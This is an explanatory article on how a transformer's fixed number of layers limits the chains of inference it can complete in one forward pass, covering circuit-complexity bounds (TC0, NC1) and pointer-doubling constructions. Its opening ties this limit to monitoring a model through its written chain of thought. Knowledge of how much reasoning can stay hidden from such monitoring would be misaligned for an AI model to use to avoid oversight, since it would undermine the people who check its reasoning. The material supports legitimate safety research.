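# How transformer depth limits the inference steps that chain in one forward pass

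## What happens in one forward pass, and what counts as an inference step?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. It produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each run is called a forward pass. A pass does many calculations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many can build on one another. Models get around this limit by writing intermediate results into the text and reading them back, which is called chain of thought. The limit matters in practice because, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, people can monitor a model by reading what it writes if long reasoning has to pass through written text.

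### The parts of a transformer

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The first transformer, a translation model introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in that first model) and adds information about the token's position in the sequence. Each position has its own vector at every layer.

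*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result. After any layer, the vector is therefore the original token vector plus everything added so far. What one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Attention, one of a layer's two parts, moves information between positions. The model computes three short vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at position i against the key at each position j, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream at position i. The weight on position j is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d), where d is the number of entries in the key. If one key matches the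 query far better than the rest, it gets nearly all the weight, and attention works as a lookup that finds the matching position and copies its value. Each layer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel.

The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Interpretability researchers credit it with recalling facts that the model stored during training. It doesn't move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this limit with a model that has no layers, which can only guess the next token from the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack".

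Language models also have a causal mask, which sets the attention weight on all later positions to zero. In training, a model predicts the next token at every position at once, and without the mask each position could copy the answer from the next one. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks the next token from those scores.

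### Why depth limits serial work

In a small puzzle, B points to F, C points to M, F points to C, and A points to B. Following four pointers from A leads through B, F and C to the answer, M. Without the connecting words, the input is nine tokens, B F C M F C A B A, and the model has to give its answer at the ninth position, which holds the starting letter.

Write h(i, ℓ) for the vector at position i after layer ℓ. Then

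h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + whatever layer ℓ computes from h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1).

Each layer computes its vectors only from those one layer below. The output at position 9 after L layers depends on vectors at layer L−1, which depend on vectors at layer L−2, and so on, reaching the input tokens after L steps. Information can therefore move between positions at most L times before the output. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument to treat a forward pass as a shallow circuit.

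Depth limits how many times a forward pass can use one result to determine where to attend next. For example, the query at position 9 in layer 3 is computed from what that position held after layer 2, so it cannot depend on what layer 3 retrieves. Distance is usually not the limit, because a single attention layer can move a token's content across thousands of positions, although some layers in current models have a shorter reach.

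The limit comes from the same design choice that made transformers fast to train. Older recurrent networks read a text token by token, so n tokens took n sequential operations. Vaswani and colleagues replaced this with a layer that connects all positions in a constant number of sequential operations. Adding ten thousand irrelevant facts to the puzzle gives every layer twenty thousand more positions to process in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same.

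In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) compare a transformer to a network of computers, each with a small memory, that alternate between calculating on their own and exchanging messages. They prove that a transformer with R + 1 layers can carry out any R-round procedure on such a network, within certain limits on memory, and that the network can imitate L transformer layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. This is a good reason to think of depth as a number of rounds of communication.

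Results also move only from lower layers to higher ones. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, give the example of Fred, who takes the day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. If a model first identifies this as a river bank in layer 6, layers 1 to 5 at all later positions run without that conclusion. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Fred footwear advice for a river bank, then answered that he was highly likely to find a cash machine there. Mozer and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the lower layers' lack of access to the conclusion, but add that newer models make this one much less often.

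Writing a token removes the lag, because the program appends the token to the text and starts a new pass that takes it as input. A result that took all L layers to compute is then available to layer 1. Programs usually store the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, but layer ℓ at the new position still reads only what those positions held after layer ℓ−1. A model that solves the puzzle by writing B, F, C and M in turn needs to make only one hop per pass.

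### Layers, hops and gates

People use "step" to mean at least three things, and many disagreements about how far a model can reason in one forward pass come from confusing them.

Each layer is one step of the model's computation. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives 26 for Google's small Gemma 3 1B and 61 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Developers of closed models rarely publish the number, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computational depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

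A hop is one step of the task, a lookup whose result determines where the next lookup goes, and the puzzle has four of them. A hop can also depend on knowledge that isn't in the text. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John, who plays quarterback, and a football game on Sunday. To work out when John plays, a model has to supply the link between quarterback and football.

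The number of hops in a problem does not determine how a model solves it. In the nine-token puzzle, M is the only letter that never stands first in a pair, so a model could pick it out without following any pointers. Experimenters have to prevent such shortcuts. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) does this by using several branches of equal length from the same starting point, so that nothing near the start reveals the right branch.

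A circuit breaks a calculation into simple arithmetic steps called gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two gates in sequence, and adding a thousand takes ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a simple nonlinear function (depth 2), the second multiplies, sums four terms and applies the function again (depth 4), and the output multiplies and sums four terms (depth 3), for a total of 9.

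The result depends on which operations count as simple. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count at most 4,490 gates in sequence. Sheffield and colleagues let one gate compute any function of two 32-bit values and get 1,954 for the same model: 22 layers of at most 73 gates each, 4 layers of at most 79 each, and 32 gates to produce the output token. Most of those gates add up long lists of numbers, so neither figure means that the model can draw thousands of inferences in a row. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a routine that rescales 16 numbers and uses no learned weights accounts for 12,200 gates of depth, more than the rest of the path combined.

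The puzzle shows that the number of hops can differ from the number of layers. The obvious method makes one hop per layer after the first. In layer 1, the second letter of each pair picks up the letter before it, so position 8 holds "A points to B". Layer 2 brings B to position 9, and layers 3, 4 and 5 bring F, C and M. This method uses five layers for four hops, and most positions do nothing useful along the way.

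While position 9 fetches B in layer 2, other positions can work too. Position 6, which holds "F points to C", can collect "B points to F" from position 2 and "C points to M" from position 4. Position 6 then holds the whole chain from B to M. In layer 3, position 9 uses B to find position 6 and copies M from it, which completes four hops in three layers.

The order of the facts matters because the mask lets each position use only earlier ones, as position 6 does with positions 2 and 4. If the facts follow the order of the chain, A B B F F C C M A, three layers get no further than C. For puzzles of this form, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* that L attention layers can chain between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 hops, depending on the order. This assumes their rules for how information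 spreads and vectors that are wide enough. The range is 3 or 4 hops for three layers and 7 to 13 for four. A three-layer model they trained reached the predicted maximum. Pointer doubling, in which every position replaces its pointer with its target's pointer, turns the same idea into a general method.

### How requirements grow with the input

Theorists usually describe how fast a task's requirements grow with the input length n. A constant requirement is the same for every n. A logarithmic one, log n, goes up by one each time n doubles. A polynomial one grows like n, n² or some other fixed power of n.

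| Input length n | Constant (here 32) | log₂ n | n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 4 | 256 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 10 | 1,048,576 |
| 1,048,576 | 32 | 20 | about 1.1 trillion |

An ordinary transformer has the same number of layers for every input. Gemma 3 1B has 26 whether the input is ten tokens long or 32,768. Its depth in gates does grow, by 8 for each doubling of the input by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count, because attention has longer lists to add up. The class TC0 avoids this growth by allowing gates with any number of inputs. If a task needs depth that grows like log n, where n is the input length, every fixed model must fail at some length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) point out in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that this leaves open what that length is, and it may be greater than anyone needs. It depends heavily on constant factors. In 32 layers, a method that uses one layer per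 doubling gets from 1 to about four billion, while one that uses four layers per doubling gets to 256.

### Expressible, learnable, used

All of this concerns whether a task is expressible at a given depth, meaning that some setting of the weights solves it. A task is learnable if training finds such a setting. Wang and colleagues prove that an expressible task can still be hard to learn. Their task chains k lookups in the input with k lookups in stored knowledge, and a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can express it. But if the training data contain only full-length problems, a broad class of learning methods that theorists use as a stand-in for ordinary training needs data or computation exponential in k. Adding easier problems to the data reduces this requirement to polynomial in k.

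Experiments also show a gap between how many steps a model has room for and how many it learns. By Tian and colleagues' count, eight layers have room for at least 127 hops. Xu and colleagues trained an eight-layer model from scratch on path-finding, and it learned strategies of up to three steps. They used ordinary next-token prediction, with the final answer as the only target. The model's vectors had only 128 numbers, but making it wider or deeper did not help.

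A language model can have enough layers for a long chain of inferences, and even have learned to carry one out in some setting, without doing so on a given problem. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) examined Llama 3.1 models on mathematics problems and found that the depth of the computation did not increase with the problem's difficulty or number of hops.

How many dependent steps fit into L layers with the best possible weights, with the weights that training finds, and in the models now in use? The answer matters most for search. Comparing a thousand moves side by side takes width, and transformers have plenty of it. But a model that must compute where one move leads before it can choose the next needs depth, and once it runs out of layers it has to write down intermediate results.

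## Which problems are out of reach for a fixed number of layers?

Some problems seem to need more rounds of communication between positions as the input grows, which a fixed number of layers cannot provide. Theorists have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a fairly small class called TC0. Most of them believe, though no one has proved, that tracking a long series of shuffles, finding a path through a graph and drawing conclusions from a set of rules are outside this class. If they are right, no fixed number of layers is enough to solve these problems at every input length.

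### Six classes of problems

In complexity theory, a circuit's gates work on single bits. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is still the length of the longest chain of gates. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length n, and study how size and depth grow with n. In the circuit classes below, size grows at most polynomially in n.

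If the circuits for different input lengths could be unrelated, someone could build the right answer for each length into its circuit, and the family could solve problems that no computer program can. Theorists therefore usually require a uniform family, in which one program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any input length. This requirement suits transformers, which use the same weights at every length.

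AC0 circuits have constant depth and are built from NOT gates, plus AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. They can add two binary numbers. A carry reaches a column if some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and a circuit can check all the starting columns at once. But AC0 circuits cannot determine whether the number of 1s in the input is odd (parity) or whether most of the bits are 1 (majority). *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) uses parity and majority to show what the weakest kinds of transformer cannot do.

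TC0 adds threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. To find the parity of n bits, a circuit feeds all of them to n threshold gates, one for each k from 1 to n. If seven bits are 1, the gates for k = 1 to 7 output 1 and the rest output 0. The next levels find the largest k whose gate outputs 1, which is the number of 1s in the input, and check whether it is odd. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) also lists multiplication, division and the addition of n numbers among the operations that TC0 circuits can perform.

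NC1 circuits have gates with two inputs, and their depth may grow in proportion to log n. L and NL limit memory instead of depth. An L program can read the input any number of times but has only about log n bits of working memory, enough to store a few positions in the input. An NL program may also guess, and it solves a problem if some series of guesses succeeds exactly when the answer is yes. P contains every problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

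| Class | Resources | Example problem | Proved smaller than the next class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates | Adding two binary numbers | Yes |
| TC0 | Constant depth; threshold gates as well | Deciding whether most bits are 1 | No |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n; two-input gates | Evaluating a formula made of trues and falses | No |
| L | About log n bits of memory | Deciding whether a path links two points in a graph | No |
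| NL | The same memory, plus guessing | The same, with one-way links | No |
| P | Polynomial time | Horn satisfiability (checking if-then rules for a contradiction) | – |

Each class contains all the ones above it. Nobody has ruled out that the last five are the same class.

Each of the examples for NC1, L, NL and P is complete for its class, which means that a simple translation turns every other problem in the class into it. If TC0 circuits could solve one of these examples, they could solve every problem in its class.

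### Why a transformer fits inside TC0

Researchers reached this result by gradually making their models of attention more realistic. Michael Hahn in 2020, and later Yiding Hao and colleagues, studied hard attention, in which each position copies from a single best match. Transformers with hard attention stay within AC0, so they cannot find a majority, which ordinary attention can do by averaging over positions. William Merrill and colleagues then studied saturated attention, which spreads its weight evenly over all the best matches, and showed that transformers using it are in non-uniform TC0. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) extended the result to ordinary attention and to uniform circuits.

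The proof's main assumption limits precision to c log n bits for an input of n tokens, where c is a constant. The vector at each position and every intermediate value must fit into that many bits. This leaves room for pointers to a few other positions, but not for a copy of the whole input. The proof then replaces each part of the transformer with a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size.

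Some parts of a transformer work on only one or two vectors at a time, such as the comparison of a query with a key. With n = 1,024 and c = 2, a vector has 20 bits and therefore n² possible values, about a million. A circuit can compute any function of this vector with a lookup table. NOT gates supply the negated bits, and one AND gate for each possible value outputs 1 only if the vector has that value. For each bit of the result, one OR gate combines the outputs of the AND gates for which that bit should be 1. The circuit has depth 3 however complicated the function is. Comparing two vectors takes a table with n⁴ rows, which is large but still polynomial in n.

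Attention also adds up values from all n positions, and a table for that would need exponentially many rows, so the proof needs threshold gates for this step. A floating-point number has digits and an exponent that sets how far to shift them. Because the exponent has at most about log n bits, the shift is at most polynomial in n, and the circuit can write every number as a whole number of polynomial length. Threshold gates can add n such numbers in constant depth, for example by first counting the 1s in each column. The circuit then converts the total back to a floating-point number and drops the lowest digits.

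Let d be the number of transformer layers and d⊕ the depth of the circuit that adds up n numbers. Turning the tokens and their positions into vectors takes depth 3. Each layer then takes

- 3 to score every pair of positions,
- d⊕ to add up the scores,
- 3 to multiply each vector by its share of the total,
- d⊕ to add up the results,
- 3 to combine the heads with the old vector and apply the feed-forward part.

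All positions and heads run side by side, so they add to the circuit's size but not to its depth. The total depth is

3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d.

For a model with 80 layers this comes to 723 + 160d⊕ at every input length.

The circuits are also uniform. A program that writes them out needs only about log n bits of memory, because it tracks little more than the current layer, the current position and n.

Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d, given a description of the circuit and an input for it. Their construction uses two layers for each level of the circuit. In the first, each wire in the description gets the value of the gate it comes from. In the second, each gate averages the values on its wires and compares the result with its threshold. An 80-layer transformer built this way can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth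 40. A layer and a level of threshold gates are therefore roughly comparable, at least with the idealised attention in this construction.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff. They add that the limits could even help learning by narrowing what a model can represent, though they have no evidence of this.

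### How much precision matters

More precision makes little difference. Chiang proves that transformers stay in TC0 even if the number of bits grows polynomially with the input. They stay in TC0 even with exact arithmetic if they use saturated attention and no layer normalization (a step that rescales vectors). Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation do not contradict the TC0 result. They assumed infinite precision, among other things, and so describe a machine that nobody can build.

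Lower precision can further limit what a transformer computes. Real models use a fixed number of bits per number, often 16. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer with constant precision can compute only functions in AC0 if it rounds after every addition. With so few digits, a running total eventually stops changing when small terms are added. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Such a model cannot compute parity or majority on long enough inputs, and this result doesn't rely on a conjecture because AC0 has been proved smaller than TC0. The rounding rule matters, however. If the hardware adds all the terms exactly and rounds only once, the sign of a sum of +1s and −1s gives the majority, however few bits the result has.

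Logarithmic precision is probably the better description of real models at the input lengths they handle. A position in a million-token input takes 20 bits to write down, and a vector of several thousand 16-bit numbers can easily hold that.

### Why five objects are harder to track than four

Working out where five cups in a row end up after a given list of rearrangements is an example of the word problem of a group. A group here is a set of rearrangements that one can combine and undo. The standard hard case is A5, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that its word problem is complete for NC1.

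Barrington's proof turns any true-or-false formula into a list of rearrangements. Let A move the cup in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let B move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Suppose a list X has the net effect A if statement x is true and no effect if x is false, and a list Y does the same with B and statement y. The proof then carries out X, then Y, then X backwards, then Y backwards.

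If x is false, X does nothing and the two runs of Y cancel. If y is false, the two runs of X cancel. If both are true, all five cups move in a single cycle, with 1 going to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. The combined list therefore computes "x and y". Since A and B also move all five cups in a single cycle, the new list can serve as a building block for a larger formula. Adding A backwards to the end of X computes "not x", because the resulting list has an effect only if x is false. "Or" can be built from "and" and "not".

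Each "and" makes the list up to four times as long, so a formula of depth log₂ n becomes a list of at most n² rearrangements, which is polynomial in n. A circuit that could track the cups in constant depth could therefore solve every problem in NC1 in constant depth.

The method works because doing and undoing two rearrangements in this interleaved order leaves a remainder, which can go into the same procedure again without limit. A group is called solvable if no remainder is left after some fixed number of rounds. The rearrangements of four objects take three rounds, while ordinary addition takes one because order does not matter and everything cancels. A5 is the smallest group that is not solvable.

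In solvable groups, a few rounds of counting can replace step-by-step tracking. For example, suppose a train on a circular track with three stations gets a long list of instructions, each either "go one station" or "turn around". To find where the train ends up, a circuit first counts the turns before each move, for all moves in parallel. If the count is odd, the move goes backwards. The circuit then subtracts the number of backward moves from the number of forward moves and takes the remainder after division by three. This takes two rounds of counting, however long the list is. For each solvable group, a fixed number of similar rounds is enough to solve the word problem, so the problem is in TC0.

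The divide extends beyond groups to all regular languages, the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. As Chiang explains, Barrington and colleagues proved in 1992 that every regular language is either complete for NC1 or in ACC0, a class inside TC0 whose gates can count remainders. Lin and Barcelo note that it is still unknown whether TC0 contains all regular languages. Some fixed-depth circuit might therefore be able to track the cups, though few theorists expect so.

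### Which conjecture each exclusion needs

If TC0 ≠ NC1, a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve the word problem of A5 or always evaluate formulas such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1), where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Chiang contrasts evaluating a formula with checking whether its brackets match, which transformers can do at any length. A fixed-depth transformer can thus verify that a formula is well formed, but probably cannot always determine whether it is true.

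Graph problems are out of reach under a weaker assumption. Deciding whether a path links two points in an undirected graph is out of reach if TC0 ≠ L, and with one-way links it is out of reach if TC0 ≠ NL. A pointer puzzle like the one with B, F, C and M is in AC0 for any fixed number of hops, such as four, but is complete for L if the number of hops can grow with the input.

Horn satisfiability is out of reach if TC0 ≠ P. A Horn rule has the form "if A and B, then C". The obvious method starts from the known facts, applies the rules until nothing new follows, and checks whether the results contradict each other. Each conclusion may depend on an earlier one, so the chain can be as long as the number of statements, and nobody knows a way to shorten all such chains substantially. Rules with two premises make the problem hard. If every rule has only one premise, applying them amounts to following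 arrows in a graph, and the problem drops from P to NL. Merrill and Sabharwal list another problem that is out of reach under the same assumption, deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence when the grammar is part of the input.

Because the classes are nested, TC0 ≠ NC1 implies all the other inequalities, but none of them implies it. The claim that Horn satisfiability is out of reach is therefore safer than the same claim about A5. The first claim would be false only if constant-depth threshold circuits could solve every problem in P.

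Two problems have been proven out of reach without relying on a conjecture. One is computing the permanent of a square matrix, which is calculated like the determinant but without the minus signs. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside TC0 under the strictest common definition of uniformity, and Chiang showed that transformers are inside that version of TC0.

The other is general planning, which means deciding whether any sequence of actions leads from a given starting state to a goal, where each action has conditions and effects. Tom Bylander showed in 1991 that this is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Polynomial memory is known to be enough for more problems than logarithmic memory, which is enough for everything in TC0, so general planning is outside TC0. This result has limited relevance to planning in practice, because the hardest cases include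 ones where the shortest plan has exponentially many steps. If only plans of polynomial length count, the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and excluding it from TC0 again requires a conjecture.

### The conjectures after 2026

AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently none of these. The result that looks closest is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic published in November with a computer-checked proof. It shows that circuits limited to addition and multiplication need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent. Circuits made of logic gates may be much more powerful. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the theorem does not imply the corresponding separation for logic-gate circuits and provides no technique for separating the traditional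 classes.

The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, and none of them separates any two of TC0, NC1, L, NL and P. One concerns L directly, but it is an equality showing that programs with logarithmic memory gain nothing from random choices. P versus NP was also still open on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow writes there that he does not expect a proof within his lifetime "by man or machine".

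The same wave of results is a reason to be somewhat cautious about unproved assumptions. Since 1999, theorists had used the exponential-time hypothesis to argue that many problems are hard. It held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c > 0. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. The exclusions for transformers do not rest on that hypothesis, but much of the support for them is likewise that nobody has found a better method.

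### From the theorem to an actual model

The TC0 result concerns inputs of unbounded length. Every actual model has a maximum input length, so it can receive only finitely many different inputs, and a large enough lookup table of depth 3 could hold the answers to all of them. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer may easily solve even the problems the result rules out when the input is short.

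The limit also concerns worst cases and exact solutions. A model counts as failing if it gets one input wrong, even if it answers nearly every input anyone would give it. Most sets of rules that people write down probably have short chains of conclusions, and whether typical instances are hard is a separate question with its own theory. Merrill and Sabharwal's setup also excludes feeding the model's output back to it, so the limit applies to one forward pass and not to a model that writes out its steps.

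For a model with 80 layers, the formula gives the depth of a circuit that can imitate the model, but not the problem length at which the model starts to fail. Finding that length would require knowing how much depth a Horn problem with, for example, 500 rules needs, and nobody can yet prove that the required depth grows at all. The TC0 theorem therefore leaves open whether an 80-layer model fails on Horn problems with fifty rules or solves every one that fits into its context window. The size of the imitating circuit doesn't settle this either, because a vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each has 8,192 bits, and a lookup table for it would have 2^8192 rows. Proofs that limit a model's width as well as its depth don't need the conjectures, but they apply to different tasks.

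## How can k lookups be chained in about log k layers?

A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot follow pointer chains of every length, but each extra layer can double the number of lookups in the chain, so a thousand lookups take about a dozen layers. Sanford and colleagues worked out this doubling method for a simple task with strings of letters. They also gave evidence that transformers of moderate width cannot use far fewer layers, and found that small transformers learn the method from examples.

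### The k-hop task

The k-hop task extends a pattern that Elhage and colleagues called an induction head. To predict the next token, a model finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The task chains k of these lookups, with each later lookup starting from the token just copied.

In the string baebcabebdea, the last letter is an a at position 12. The previous a is at position 6 and a b follows it, so one hop gives b. The second hop starts from that b, at position 7. The b before it is at position 4 and a c follows, so two hops give c. A third hop fails because the string has no earlier c.

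Write X_i for the letter at position i. Then

find¹(i) = the largest j ≤ i for which X_{j−1} = X_i, or 0 if there is none,

find^k(i) = find¹(find^{k−1}(i)),

hop_k(X)_i = the letter at position find^k(i), or a blank if find^k(i) = 0.

In the example, find¹(12) = 7 and find²(12) = 5. The model has to give hop_k at every position, not only the last.

Each lookup starts where the previous one ended, and making one hop per layer takes k + 1 layers. But every position has exactly one pointer, which depends only on the string, not on where the chain started. Pointers never lead to the right, so the causal mask does not hide any of them.

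### Pointer doubling

Pointer doubling replaces each pointer with its target's pointer. It can shorten every chain at once because all the pointers exist from the start. The table shows this for nine items in a closed loop.

| Item | Start (1 hop) | After round 1 (2 hops) | After round 2 (4 hops) | After round 3 (8 hops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | G | H | F |
| B | H | E | I | G |
| C | I | F | D | E |
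| D | G | B | E | A |
| E | C | I | A | H |
| F | A | D | B | I |
| G | B | H | C | D |
| H | E | C | F | B |
| I | F | A | G | C |

A first points to D, and D points to G, so after round 1 A points to G. After round 1 G points to H, so after round 2 A points to H. After round 2 H points to F, so after round 3 A points to F. Following the original arrows one by one from A gives D, G, B, H, E, C, I and F, which confirms that F is eight hops away.

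Doubling takes 27 lookups here, while following the chain from A takes only eight. A transformer makes the extra lookups in parallel, so only the three rounds add to its depth. But the method requires each item to have a single pointer known in advance. If a step has to combine several earlier results, there may be no such pointer to double.

### The construction in a transformer

Sanford and colleagues use two layers to set up the pointers and the remaining layers to double them, with one attention head per layer.

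In layer 1, every position copies the letter to its left. In layer 2, position i searches for find¹(i), the most recent position whose left neighbour is the letter X_i, and stores that position's letter and number. The stored number serves as a pointer. From layer 3 on, every position attends to the position its pointer points to and copies the pointer stored there. This doubles the number of hops a pointer spans at each layer, from one after layer 2 to two after layer 3, four after layer 4, and 2^(ℓ−2) after layer ℓ.

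Position 11 of the example string holds an e. After layer 2, it points to position 9, which points to 8, which points to 4, which points to 2. In layer 3, position 11 copies the pointer at 9 and now points to 8, while position 8 copies the pointer at 4 and points to 2. In layer 4, position 11 copies the new pointer at 8 and points to 2, which holds an a, completing four hops in four layers.

The first hop takes two layers because a key in layer 1 depends only on the letter at its own position, so a query can find an earlier *a* but not the letter after it. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a single layer cannot make even one hop unless its size grows in proportion to the length of the string. More heads help only a little. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one attention-only layer with k heads cannot make k + 1 hops.

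The vectors' width stays constant because a pointer is only a position number. The construction places the N positions evenly around a circle and uses each position's two coordinates as its key. A query with the target's coordinates scores 1 at the target and slightly less everywhere else. With 100 positions, the next-best score is 0.998. Multiplying all scores by 10,000 leaves each neighbour with less than a hundred-millionth of the target's weight. The numbers need only about log N bits. The proof assumes that the feed-forward part can compute any function of a single vector, but a real feed-forward part can only approximate this.

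If k is not a power of two, each position stores a second pointer, whose span grows by each of the powers of two that sum to k. For k = 13, which is 1 + 4 + 8, the second pointer spans one hop, then five, then 13. One head is still enough, because a position reads both pointers from the same place.

The theorem puts the number of layers at ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

| Hops k | Layers by the theorem | Layers at one hop each |
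|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 21 | 1,000,001 |

When k is not a power of two, the construction in the printed proof needs one more layer than the theorem states. For k = 13, the theorem gives five layers, but the longest pointers span only four hops when layer 5 begins. A position can therefore read only from four hops away, and the pointers it finds there reach at most four hops further, so five layers cover at most eight hops. A sixth layer is enough to reach 13. The construction takes 12 layers for 1,000 hops and 22 for 1,000,000, which is still logarithmic growth.

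Doubling also extends to graphs, where an item can point to several others. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) give computer-checked proofs that a transformer with L ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(L−3) steps ahead in a graph search.

### Why far fewer layers are probably not enough

The evidence for a lower limit comes from comparing transformers with networks of computers. The formal model of these networks, massively parallel computation, describes a large cluster in which each machine's memory is much smaller than the input. In each round, a machine can send and receive only as much data as fits in its memory.

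A transformer that imitates a cluster of machines has to keep their messages separate, but attention delivers an average, so two messages sent to the same position arrive mixed together. Sanford and colleagues solve this by writing each message into several slots of the sender's vector, along with a mark that each slot is in use. They choose the slots so that at least one copy of every message arrives in a slot that no other message uses. The receiver uses the marks to find the slots that contain a single message and ignores the rest. The vectors' width must grow as the fourth power of a machine's memory, so the result is useful only if each machine's memory is smaller than the fourth root of the input length.

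The lower limit on depth depends on the opposite direction, simulating a transformer on a cluster. One machine per token computes that token's query, key and value, and one machine per pair of tokens computes the attention score. A token's machine does not have enough memory to send its key to all N pair machines at once, so relay machines pass it on in a tree. The tree has a constant number of levels, so each layer takes a constant number of rounds. A problem that needs many rounds on every cluster with about N² machines therefore also needs many transformer layers.

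According to the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, the number of rounds needed to tell a single ring of n points from two separate rings of n/2 points grows at least like log n. The conjecture allows polynomially many machines but limits each machine's memory to at most n^δ for some δ < 1. Every point has exactly two neighbours in both cases, so a small piece of the graph does not reveal the answer.

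Sanford and colleagues turn this ring problem into a k-hop string, with k points and k links. They write a link between points 1 and 2 as nine symbols:

⋆ 1 † 2 1 † 2 ⋆ _

If the chain arrives from further right with a 1, the first hop lands on the second †, because the latest 1 in this block comes just before it. The earlier † comes just before a 2, so the second hop lands on 2. If the chain arrives with a 2, the two hops pass through ⋆ and end on 1. Either way, two hops cross one link, so k hops cross k/2 links. The string repeats the whole list of links k/2 times, so the next link is always available further left. After k hops, the chain is back where it started if there are two rings, or on the opposite side if there is one.

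If the conjecture is true, the number of layers needed for k hops grows at least like log k, provided that the width of the vectors times the number of heads stays below k^(1−ε) for some constant ε > 0. Without such a limit, a position could collect the whole string in one very wide vector, and its feed-forward part, which the proof treats as unlimited, could compute the answer.

The width condition also makes it hard to apply the result to current models. A string built from k links is about 4.5k² symbols long. For a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, k must exceed 4,096 even without counting the heads, so the string would have more than 75 million symbols. The result shows how the requirement grows for very long chains, but it sets no exact limit for a model of ordinary size.

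A proof of the conjecture seems distant. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) note in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that a cluster can solve every problem in NC1 in a constant number of rounds. The ring problem is in L, so proving that it takes more than a constant number of rounds would prove that NC1 is smaller than L, which nobody has done. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) still describes a number of layers proportional to log k as necessary and sufficient under a widely believed assumption.

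### Recurrent networks and cheaper forms of attention

A recurrent network reads the string from left to right, but the chain runs from right to left. By the time the network reaches the starting letter, it has passed every position that the chain will visit. A transformer can look back at those positions, but a recurrent network has only its memory, which is usually much smaller than the string.

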